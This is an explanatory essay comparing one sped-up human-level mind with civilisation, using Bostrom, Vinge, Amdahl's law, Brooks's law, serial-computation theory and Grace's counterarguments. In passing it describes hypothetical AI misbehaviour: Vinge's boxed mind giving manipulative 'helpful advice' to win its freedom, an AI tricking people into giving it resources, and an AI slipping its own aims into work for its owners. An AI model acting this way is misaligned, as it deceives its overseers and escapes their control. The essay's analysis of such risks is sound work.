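# Could one fast human-level mind outdo civilisation? Speed, numbers and access to the world

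## What is being compared: speed, numbers and quality of thought

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that thinks the way people do, only much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outperform human thinking. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described such minds two decades earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Such a mind is easy to imagine because we only have to picture an able person with far more time, not work out what a thought beyond human reach would be like.

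It is harder to say whether more time would be enough. Humanity has more than eight billion people, who divide up their work, write down what they learn, and own the laboratories and factories. A single mind thinking a thousand times faster than any of them might overtake them all, or it might spend most of its time waiting for them.

A *human-equivalent mind* is a system that thinks about as well as a capable human, step for step, whatever its speed. Its *speed-up factor* is how many times faster than a human it does the same thinking.

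### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom described three ways a system could far exceed a single human mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, repeats his analogy between this last form and the gap between humans and other animals.

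*Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's condition for the collective form, which is that the group must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Present-day humanity does not qualify because it is itself a current system and cannot outstrip itself. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community for a different reason, that they do many things worse than one brain does. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

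A fast mind would exploit that slowness. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee may step in, in the time one person takes to react, but the company as a whole does no new thinking. Its managers did their thinking months or years earlier, when they wrote the procedures and put an employee there.

Bostrom also held that each of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all of them could do the same things in the long run. This may well be right, but once a fast mind designs a better one, it has gone beyond the human level, and what happens next is no longer evidence of what speed alone can do.

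### How much time a speed-up buys

Bostrom's own figures are vivid. In the passage that Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes from the book, an emulation of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend drops a teacup, the 10,000-fold mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which comes to 75 minutes.)

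The conversion is plain multiplication, and it applies to waiting as much as to thinking:

| Speed-up factor | One calendar day feels like | A one-second delay feels like | A three-week cell culture feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | under 2 minutes | nearly 6 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 17 minutes | 57 years |
| 10,000 | 27 years | nearly 3 hours | 575 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 12 days | 57,000 years |

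A mind sped up 1,000 times would fit 8,000 hours of thought, about four years of full-time work, into an eight-hour working day. A biologist thinking at that speed could plan an experiment over what felt like several years, start it the same evening, and then wait what felt like a working lifetime for the cells to grow. Signals would also seem slower. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on minds sped up a million times, puts the apparent speed of light for such a mind at 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. At a factor of 1,000 the delays are shorter, but a message from London to New York and back would still take more than half a minute of the mind's own time. Very fast minds would therefore benefit from being small and keeping what they need nearby.

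The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, looked at what happens when an agent speeds up and its surroundings do not. From its own point of view, the agent becomes "deprived of information". It has more time to reflect on each observation, so its decisions are better reasoned, but it learns less about the world for every hour it spends thinking. Per calendar day, it still sees at least as much as a slow mind would in the same position. Hutter suspected that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a limited amount of information.

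*How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, gives a rough estimate of how much faster than a brain physics would allow a mind to run. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if matching a single neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the mind could still run 10,000 times faster. This is not a forecast for any particular machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) noted in *Fast Thinking* that if molecules inside each neuron take part in the computing, an electronic copy might struggle even to keep pace with the brain. He thought this unlikely, and today's language models, which already write far faster than people, do not work by copying neurons.

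### Is speed different from quality?

Vinge called fast thinking of this kind "weak superhumanity", but thought it could still be dangerous. Vinge's example was a person locked in a house, whose only contact is a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the person's own time, Vinge argued, the person would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also guessed, without giving a reason, that such a fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million-fold speed-up, three weeks of outside time would be about 57,000 years for the mind.

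Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human mind running faster, but he found it hard to say what else it would involve. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived for a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. He clearly doubted that it would, unless someone rewired it first. Hutter likewise observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs but no faster.

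There is a respectable argument that the distinction between speed and quality of thought is an illusion. A person with paper, a pencil and unlimited time can carry out any computation that a computer can. In the 1940s Alan Turing did this with a "paper machine", written instructions for playing chess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, the person following the instructions need not know how to play, or even that the moves belong to a game. If a much better mind than ours is also a computation, a human could run it by hand, and the two would differ only in how long they took.

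Dennett cites an estimate that the human brain performs a million billion operations per second. Someone performing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of thought. Someone working a million times faster would still need about 32 years.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them needed to know Portuguese, because they had the program. A computer would do the same work faster, but somebody would still have to write the program. Being able to follow any program doesn't help in finding the right one, and finding it is most of what people mean by intelligence.

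Speed and quality of thought are distinct, but the boundary between them is blurred. Hutter points out that many algorithms give better answers when they have more computing time. Some reach the best possible answer in the limit on well-defined search and planning problems, but they tend to level off short of it on messier problems that involve learning. Similarly, a chess player will usually find a better move in an hour than in a minute. As a rough test, speed is enough if a capable person with the same information, plenty of notepaper and centuries to spare would solve the problem. Extra time to think won't be enough if the problem needs an idea that the person could never form, or a fact that nobody has yet measured.

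### What the other side has

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time job takes up about 2,000 of them. A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 that never sleeps therefore does about 4,400 working years of thinking in each calendar year, as much as the staff of a large research institute. Humanity employs millions of researchers, who together do something like a thousand times as many hours of research thinking as the fast mind. This comparison leaves out the engineers, nurses, machinists and farmers who also solve problems all day.

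Any advantage the fast mind has must therefore come from something other than volume. One possible source is *serial speed*, meaning how quickly a single line of thought advances when each step needs the result of the step before. Another is its freedom from *coordination overhead*, the time and information that people lose when they divide up work, communicate and combine the results. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. It considers one exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches within a group, and answers that a single fast mind could take different approaches at different times. It may be able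 to, although people tend to find it difficult to disagree with themselves. The conclusion is also limited to comparable collectives, such as a thousand people against one mind running at 1,000 times normal speed, and so does not cover the whole of humanity.

Civilisation also has *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and tools that generations have built up and that no individual could invent alone. Much of the written part is freely available, and a fast mind could read it quickly. Skills that people learn through practice are harder to copy. Civilisation has institutions too, such as courts, markets, universities and armies. And people control the energy supply and nearly all of the equipment, which gives them *physical access*, the ability to measure, test, build or move things in the world. A fast mind starts with only what its owners have connected it to, though it might gain the use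 of more by hiring, persuading or tricking people.

Humanity can also raise its joint problem-solving capacity. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom noted that it can do this by adding people, drawing more of the existing population into productive work, or building better tools for collaboration. However, organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* includes his remark that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be wiser or better off.

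### Three meanings of "advantage"

People who argue about whether a fast mind would outdo humanity are often answering different questions. Some compare output, such as how much research each side would produce in a year. Some imagine a contest and ask who would get their way if the two sides were opposed. Others imagine a race, where all that counts is who reaches a particular technology first.

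Numbers matter most for total output, and humanity has the advantage there. A participant in the reading-group discussion *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* complained that writers gloss over this, and observed that the effort going into one project may grow enormously and still fall far short of the whole world's. The comparison also depends on how intelligence is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that one measure of intelligence can rise without limit while another does not. It also cautions that even a merely proportional speed-up in AI research could be dangerously fast, so a fast mind would not be safe to ignore just because humanity's total output was greater.

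A contest depends on things other than output. Vinge's prisoner produces next to nothing and wins by talking to the right person. Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, and that it matters relative to the pace of events. He imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. Only the faster machine can steer a body through the real world. An opponent who reacts too late is in much the same position as the slower machine, however good the eventual decision. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further, suggesting that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose objection appears in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Both could be right about different contests,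 since a fast mind would do well in a market that trades by the millisecond but badly in a dispute with whoever controls its electricity.

A race is different again, because the total amount of work hardly matters. Suppose a new technology needs ten years of thinking, in which every step depends on the one before, and then two years of tests that nobody can speed up. A human team needs twelve years. A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 and a laboratory needs two years and four days, though the rest of humanity publishes far more research on other subjects in that time. Without a laboratory, the mind finishes the design within a week but never produces the technology. If the human team has an eleven-year head start, it wins by about a year. Real projects are rarely this simple, and computer scientists have studied for decades how much of the work in them has to happen in sequence.

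## Theory of serial and parallel work

Computer scientists measure a task by its *work*, the total number of operations, and its *depth*, the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (Karczmarz and Pilarski, 2026) uses both measures to assess algorithms that run on many processors at once. Extra processors can share the work but cannot reduce the depth, because each operation in the chain has to wait for the previous result.

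The same applies to people. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 years of thinking, including five years for the longest chain of dependent steps. No workforce of ordinary people, however large and well organised, can finish it in under five years. A human-equivalent mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 finishes the whole project in one year. If the project instead requires a million years of thinking and the chain still takes five, the fast mind needs 1,000 years, while a million perfectly organised people need at most six.

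A mind that thinks s times faster than a person will finish a project before an unlimited number of perfectly coordinated people if the longest chain of dependent steps makes up more than 1/s of the work. For a mind 1,000 times faster, that threshold is 0.1 per cent, which many single projects probably exceed. Human research as a whole does not, since a botanist rarely has to wait for a metallurgist's result. Many people can also act in many places at once. A thousand nurses can turn a thousand patients at the same moment, which one fast mind with one robot can't do.

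### Amdahl's law and waiting for the world

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the best-known version of this argument at a conference in 1967, where he defended single fast processors against plans to build machines from many slower ones. The formula that now carries his name is easy to derive. Let a task take one unit of time. A fraction p of it speeds up by a factor s, and the rest stays as it was. The task now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall speed-up is

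S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl was concerned with the part of a program that cannot be divided among processors. A fast mind can do that part faster, but it still has to wait for cells to grow, metal to cool and committees to meet. Suppose a project takes 100 months, 90 of them thinking and ten of them waiting. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in less than three days but still wait ten months. It would complete the project about 9.9 times as fast, and an infinitely fast mind only ten times as fast.

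| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall gain, 100-fold thinker | Overall gain, 1,000-fold thinker | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Increasing the mind's speed from 100-fold to 1,000-fold barely speeds up the project in the 90% row, but makes it more than five times faster in the bottom row. For most laboratory science, then, the share of the project spent waiting matters more than whether the mind is a hundred or a thousand times faster.

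Suppose 60 of the 90 months of thinking can be divided among people and the other 30 have to happen in order. A thousand people who lose no time to coordination would finish the 60 months of divisible work in about two days, but they would still need 30 months for the remaining thinking and 10 for waiting. Overall, they would be 2.5 times as fast as one person, while the fast mind would be 9.9 times as fast.

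### Do the proportions stay fixed?

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project, with the same amount of waiting whoever does the thinking. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually use it on a bigger problem. Weather forecasters with a thousand times as many processors use a finer grid rather than producing the same forecast a little sooner.

Gustafson therefore measured the proportions on the fast machine's clock instead of the slow one's, which gives a very different answer. Suppose the 1,000-fold mind takes on a project that keeps it thinking for nine months and waiting for one. An ordinary thinker would need 9,000 months for the thinking and one for the waiting, so the fast mind is about 900 times faster. The earlier project was also "90% thinking", but on the ordinary thinker's clock. To gain as much as this one does, a project must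 be able to make good use of 750 years of ordinary thought for every month of tests. There may well be such projects in mathematics, but it is harder to believe that a drug trial would be one.

A fast mind can also plan a project so that it needs less testing or runs more tests at the same time. Halving the ten months of waiting in the original example raises the overall gain from 9.9 to nearly 20. If the waiting consists of ten separate one-month tests and the mind runs them all together, the gain is about 92. This requires ten sets of equipment, and no test can depend on the result of another.

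Sometimes thought can remove such a dependence. Imagine 1,024 parts, exactly one of them faulty, and a test that takes a day and reveals whether any chosen group of parts contains the fault. The obvious method is to test half the parts, then half of the suspect half, and so on, which takes ten days because each test depends on the result of the last. The same number of tests can be done in one day if the parts are numbered from 0 in binary, which takes ten digits. Each test is assigned to one digit and covers all the parts that have a 1 in that place. The results then give the number of the faulty part, with a 1 for each positive test and a 0 for each negative one.

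Most experiments are harder to run in parallel. If every test has a yes-or-no result, and each result decides which experiment makes sense next, then covering every possible path through ten rounds in advance takes 1,023 experiments. Twenty rounds take more than a million. A mind that cannot run that many has to go round by round, and its minimum time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. It still has an advantage over a human team, which might spend weeks between rounds analysing data and arguing about what to try next.

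Batching can make a fast mind forget its own work. A programmer sped up 1,000 times who waits 30 seconds for a computer to build a program experiences a wait of over eight hours. They could use the time to write other parts of the program, then test them together. With slower tests, they would return to code they had last thought about years earlier by their own clock, and would have to relearn it.

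### What coordination costs a group

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the difficulty of speeding up work by adding people in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from the people who are already busiest. Somebody also has to divide up the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

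The work of communicating grows faster than the group. Each of n people has n − 1 possible partners, but multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 communication channels. Ten people have 45 channels, and a thousand have 499,500.

This could cancel out the benefit of extra workers. Suppose everyone spends 1% of a 40-hour week, or 24 minutes, keeping up with each colleague. A group of n people then does the useful work of n(1 − 0.01(n − 1)) full-time workers. Output peaks at about 25 workers' worth when the group has 50 members, then falls. At 101 members it reaches zero, because keeping up with colleagues takes the whole week. Real groups avoid that problem because most people never speak to most of their colleagues, and the example shows why large groups have to limit contact in this way. A single mind doesn't have to spend any time keeping up with colleagues.

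Hierarchy is the usual remedy. If everyone except the person at the top has exactly one boss, a thousand people need only 999 links. The drawback is that messages have to pass through more people. With ten subordinates to a manager, an organisation of 1,111 people has four levels, and a message between two people at the bottom may have to be passed on six times. An organisation of nine million people would need eight levels and up to 14 hand-overs. Each hand-over takes time, and somebody may leave out an important detail.

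Modular design reduces how much people need to talk. If a thousand people are divided into 100 teams of ten, with a channel between every two people in a team and one between each pair of teams, the number of channels falls from 499,500 to 9,450. This works if the teams agree in advance on what each will deliver to the others and then ignore how the others do it. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1972 for hiding the inside of each module from everyone else. Brooks called this a mistake in The Mythical Man-Month, but wrote twenty years later that Parnas had been right. However, somebody has to draw the boundaries before the work starts, when they know least about it, and a problem that turns out to cross several boundaries can take a modular organisation a very long time to solve.

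*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) proposes a model that suits such organisations, the Boolean circuit. This is a network of logic gates that each do one small, local job and pass their output to other gates, which can reuse it. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the longest path from input to output is its depth. If human groups are like this, a new department adds to the size and a new layer of approval adds to the depth.

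Some coordination delays are unavoidable, however well a group organises itself. Blin, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition*, studied networks whose members can exchange only short messages with their direct neighbours, once per round. In one such problem, everyone with fewer than three links leaves the network, which may leave some neighbours with fewer than three, so those leave too, and so on. They proved that working out whether anyone remains at the end can take a number of rounds that grows roughly as the square root of the membership, even in networks where the greatest distance between two members grows only as the logarithm of the membership. Ignoring smaller factors, that is about 1,000 rounds for a million members, although a message could cross the whole network in a few dozen.

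### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The argument so far assumes that nobody will find a way to split some long chains of reasoning into parts that can be worked on at the same time. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that such chains are common. Writing about machine learning, they hold that progress in reasoning, decision making and modelling changing systems needs more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They use Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra people help little.

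Their definition of *inherently serial* comes from circuit theory. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit of polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth can solve it. This means the number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, but the number of steps may grow only as a fixed power of the size's logarithm. Any problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial. For an input of a million items, the base-two logarithm is about 20, so a depth of the logarithm squared would be about 400 steps, where a plain sequential method might take a million.

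Nobody has proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that some are, as most complexity theorists do. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. NC, or Nick's Class, contains the problems that parallel circuits can solve in the way just described. The formal assumption is that NC is strictly smaller than P. If the two were equal, every problem in P would have a fast parallel solution.

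The central example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the output of a diagram of logic gates from a given set of inputs. The obvious method is to go through the gates in order, so that each gate's inputs are ready when its turn comes. The problem is P-complete, which means that any problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P.

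Predicting a physical system can involve the same difficulty. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer that works by bouncing billiard balls off walls and each other. Anyone who could predict where such balls end up without following the collisions could skip ahead in any computation. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about grids of cells that change according to their neighbours, finding the best course of action over many steps, and mathematical word problems.

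They also cite experiments in which language models, tested on several sets of mathematics problems, did better with longer chains of reasoning than with a majority vote among shorter ones, for the same total amount of generated text. In another, which simulated a walking humanoid, a neural network with twice as many layers beat one sixteen times as wide. These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence about teams, because voters who never see each other's work are about the least effective team possible.

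A process can run step by step without being serial in the sense that matters. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, but Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the extra steps never let them solve an inherently serial problem. A fast mind that spent a thousand years repeating the same thoughts would be in a similar position.

Liu and colleagues set limits on the hypothesis. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most cases in practice. For example, predicting the motion of many colliding balls may require following every collision, but a formula gives the position of a single planet orbiting a star at any date. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and easier to find in parallel. For problems outside P, the main obstacle is the amount of work. If the only method is to try every combination of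 yes-or-no choices, a 1,000-fold speed-up lets a mind handle about ten more choices in the same time, and nine million workers could handle about 23 more, but neither helps much if the problem has a thousand choices.

The definition is also stricter than a human team would need. A method that cut a million steps to a thousand would be a great success for any real project, yet the problem would still count as inherently serial. Blin and colleagues report that nobody knows whether even such a polynomial speed-up exists for the circuit value problem, and that they consider it unlikely. Karczmarz and Pilarski likewise know of no parallel method whose depth is clearly below the length of the original sequence.

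However, a problem can look serial when it isn't. Liu and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a problem is probably serial if the natural way to solve it is a long line of dependent steps. The puzzle of the departing network members fits that description. So does the version in which people leave only when they have fewer than two links, since one departure still sets off the next. Yet Blin and colleagues found a shortcut for this second version. The people who remain are exactly those who lie on a loop or on a path between loops, and the network can compute this in about the time a message takes to cross it.

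### Do the results of 2026 change the assumption?

AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in 2026, and overturned some results that researchers had treated as safe assumptions. The most relevant of these was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed about 25 years earlier. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of simple conditions, and the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of values, n. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, describes the OpenAI algorithm that refuted it as taking roughly exp(n/√log n) time. That still grows very quickly, but more slowly than the hypothesis allowed.

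This does not affect the serial assumption, that NC is smaller than P. The exponential time hypothesis was about the total work in a problem that probably lies outside P, while the serial assumption is about depth in problems where the total work is manageable. Several other results from the autumn don't affect the assumption either, for the same reason. One of them is a computer-checked proof by Anthropic's Claude of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains, the proof rules out small arithmetic circuits for a quantity called the permanent and leaves P versus NP open.

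An OpenAI model may also have shown that a circuit which checks a list for duplicates needs slightly more gates than a fixed multiple of the list's length. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed the argument in a long paper on matrix multiplication, and specialists have yet to confirm it. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear. The new bound, if it holds, applies to the number of gates, not the circuit's depth. Such a small improvement would be news because mathematicians can prove so little about what circuits cannot do, which is also why the gap between NC and P is still an assumption.

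*On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (2026) builds on work by Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf, who found the first fast parallel method that makes no random choices for a pairing problem, such as giving every worker a suitable job. A method that used random choices had existed since 1979. The discovery adds to the list of problems that parallel machines can solve quickly, but pairing was not one of the P-complete problems on which the assumption rests.

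Blin and colleagues still treated the circuit value problem as open in November 2026, after most of these results, so the assumption has survived, though perhaps with a little less authority. The exponential time hypothesis had also supported hundreds of studies. It did have prominent doubters, including Ryan Williams of MIT, who told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview The Standard printed as *Shock, vindication, regret*.

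Even a proof that NC equals P would not show that many slower minds could match one fast one. The theory lets the number of processors grow as any fixed power of the problem's size, and a method that needed the fifth power would require 10^15 workers for an input of only a thousand items, over 100,000 times the world's population. The theory also assumes that communication between processors takes almost no time, whereas Brooks described how communication slows large teams of programmers.

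### The parallel exponent, worked through

Forecasters of AI research and economists who build growth models often summarise all of this in one number, the *parallel exponent* λ. It lies between 0 and 1, and N workers advance a project N^λ times as fast as one worker. A thousand workers are therefore a thousand times as fast as one if λ = 1, and no faster than one if λ = 0. Forecasters have suggested values around 0.4 and 0.55 for AI research, but acknowledge that there is little evidence to determine the number.

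UNESCO's 2021 science report counted just under nine million researchers worldwide, in full-time equivalents, for 2018. Rounding up to nine million gives the following speeds at which one worker would match the group:

| Number of workers | Matching speed if λ = 0.4 | Matching speed if λ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 45 |
| 9,000,000 | about 600 | about 6,700 |

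At λ = 0.4, a mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 outpaces all the world's researchers together. At λ = 0.55, the researchers are nearly seven times as fast as the mind. The two are equally fast at a λ of about 0.43, which is well within the range that reasonable people defend. Small changes in how the work is counted also move this crossover point. If the mind never sleeps, and so does about 4,400 working years of thinking in a year, the crossover rises to about 0.52.

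The bottom row is also a strange comparison because it puts every researcher on earth on one project. In a race for a particular technology, the fast mind would compete with a team, and it would be far ahead of a team of a thousand at either value of λ. To match it, a rival project would need about 285,000 people at λ = 0.55 and about 32 million at λ = 0.4. NASA's Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, though most of them were not researchers.

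A more basic reason to distrust the table is that it uses the same λ all the way down to one person, although the values come from considering modest changes in the size of a large team. For such changes, 0.4 sounds plausible. It implies that 1,000 researchers are worth 100 who work 2.5 times as fast. But it also implies that a laboratory of 1,000 is worth a single average researcher working at 16 times normal speed, an exchange few laboratory directors would accept.

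One reason is breadth of expertise. The first few people to join a project often bring skills it lacked, such as statistics, chip design or microscope repair, but the nine-hundredth programmer adds much less. A fast mind can learn some of the missing skills by studying. At 1,000 times human speed, five years of training take less than two days, although this works better for statistics than for manual skills such as microscope repair.

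Diversity of approach is harder to replace. A thousand people start from different assumptions, and a stubborn minority may keep working on an idea that everyone else has dismissed. A lone mind chooses each new approach with the same judgement that got it stuck. A thousand years of subjective thought could make this worse if the mind grows more attached to its early choices.

Memory would also limit a single human-equivalent mind. In a laboratory of a thousand people, each person has the details of one area fresh in mind, whereas the single mind would have to rely on notes for anything it had not thought about in subjective decades. It could write excellent notes and would have time to reread them, but it would often have to realise it had forgotten something before it thought to look.

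These considerations all suggest that λ is higher for the first few workers than for later ones, which can change the total a lot. If λ is 0.8 up to 100 people and 0.4 beyond that, nine million researchers would match one worker at about 3,800 times normal speed instead of 600. The figure could also be lower than 600. If λ is 0.55 up to 1,000 people and then drops to 0.2 as researchers begin to duplicate each other's work, it is about 280.

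A low λ may reflect a shortage of equipment rather than the difficulty of working together. When an AI company doubles its research staff without buying more computers, everyone waits longer for a turn on the machines, and that alone keeps progress from doubling. Anyone who estimates λ from such a company will count the shortage of computers as a weakness of large groups, even though a single fast mind would have to wait for the same machines.

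## Arguments about where human power comes from

A count of workers and hours leaves out the materials and knowledge that each worker gets from others. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on steel that other people made and on equations worked out by people who are mostly long dead. If human power comes mainly from such contributions, a machine could match any one person's intellect and still be far less powerful than that person's society.

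### Alice and Bob

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has better ways of working with other people, such as banks and the internet, whereas Alice might attend an occasional gathering of several tribes. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you nearly nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Anthropologists have tested how much cumulative culture matters, but the comparison is persuasive even without their results.

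Speeding Alice up would not help her much. At 1,000 times normal speed she would have fifty years of thought every 18 days, which might be enough to work out that seeds grow where people drop them. Smelting copper would be much harder. She would need the right ore, charcoal, a furnace and many failed attempts, each of which would take hours or days however fast she thought. After thirty years her tribe would probably be the best fed in the region, but still far from able to build a radio.

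Grace accepts that an AI, unlike Alice, could probably get most of what it needs from humanity's stock of information by reading, and guesses that AI systems would do this better than people. Someone reading at 1,000 times a pace of 250 words a minute would finish about 3,600 ordinary books a day, but would still need roughly 19 years for the 25 million or so catalogued books in the Library of Congress. Language models have a quicker route, because they are trained on a vast amount of text before anyone uses them. But text leaves out much of what people learn from habit, from working alongside someone, or from owning a factory whose layout reflects choices that nobody wrote down. Grace thinks AI systems could probably learn these things too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

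This reply applies even to a single fast mind, because reading needs no copies or helpers, and it closes much of the gap between Alice and Bob. But Bob is one of hundreds of millions of people who use the same shops and libraries, and Grace argues that being cleverer than one's neighbours brings surprisingly little advantage. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Among humans, geniuses today live much as average people do. By the estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

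Grace uses chess to answer the possible objection that people are too similar in ability for such comparisons to mean much. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. This shows that people differ a lot, and that ability can be decisive, since a player with a 2,000-point advantage would win essentially every game. Much of that advantage comes from practice, which a fast mind could get through in days. The income figures compare people who all think at roughly the same speed, so they are weak evidence about a mind that does 4,400 working years of thinking in one year.

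### Von Neumann's afternoon

Grace's other main example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an extraordinarily able scientist, joined it. She thinks a few individuals may have saved the project from needing twice as many person-years, though the most likely candidates were managers more than scientists. Someone twice as clever as everybody else gets a larger share of the technology everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. She says people are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand if they expect a mind somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project.

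The factor is much smaller for a fast mind. A hundred thousand people working for three years do 300,000 person-years of work, which would take a 1,000-fold mind about 68 years if all of it were thinking. But most of the workforce built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If 5,000 of the workers were scientists and engineers who spent their time thinking, they did 15,000 person-years of work. That would take the fast mind about three and a half years, which is close to how long the Manhattan Project took. A 10,000-fold mind would need four months.

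John von Neumann thinking at 10,000 times normal speed might have replaced the theorists at Los Alamos, but he would still have needed the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to produce the uranium and plutonium for a bomb. He would also have needed experiments. Physicists learned only in 1944, by measuring early samples, that plutonium from a reactor fissions spontaneously too often for the simplest bomb design to work.

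In a note, Grace allows that one mind can sometimes overtake all of society at once. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then humanity as a whole can't either, and the first AI that can has overtaken everyone. Speed might produce a few such cases. For example, no individual could finish a proof that would take one person 200 years of continuous attention. A series of people could finish it, though slowly, but only if each could pass on what they had understood.

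### Jobs, money and trust

Someone who knows how to make something may still not be allowed to make it. Grace argues that the power people get from society depends on whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, whether they are citizens and, in rare cases, whether they are president. People may decide to give AI systems few of these advantages. An AI without legal rights would find it harder to trade or take part in politics. It might not earn wages either, because its owners could make it work without paying it. They would sell its labour and keep the money, and the customers would get its ideas. An AI in that position could gain influence only through the work it did for its owners, for instance by writing advertisements that sold the product and also slightly furthered its own aims.

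One fast mind would not be an economic rival to humanity even if it were paid for all its work. If it could sell all 4,400 working years at $60,000 each, it would earn $264 million a year. That would pay for a good laboratory, but it is less than 0.0003 per cent of world output. It could earn more, since some customers would pay a large premium to get a design tomorrow instead of in three years, or less, since few customers have thousands of years of work waiting.

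Trust is another obstacle. Grace notes that an AI with slightly wrong goals does a slightly worse job, and that employers who cannot check an AI's goals have reason to avoid it even if those goals are fine. Thinking faster doesn't help, because people build trust at their own pace. The law does not treat software as a person, so the mind would also need a person or company to rent the building and sign for the chemicals.

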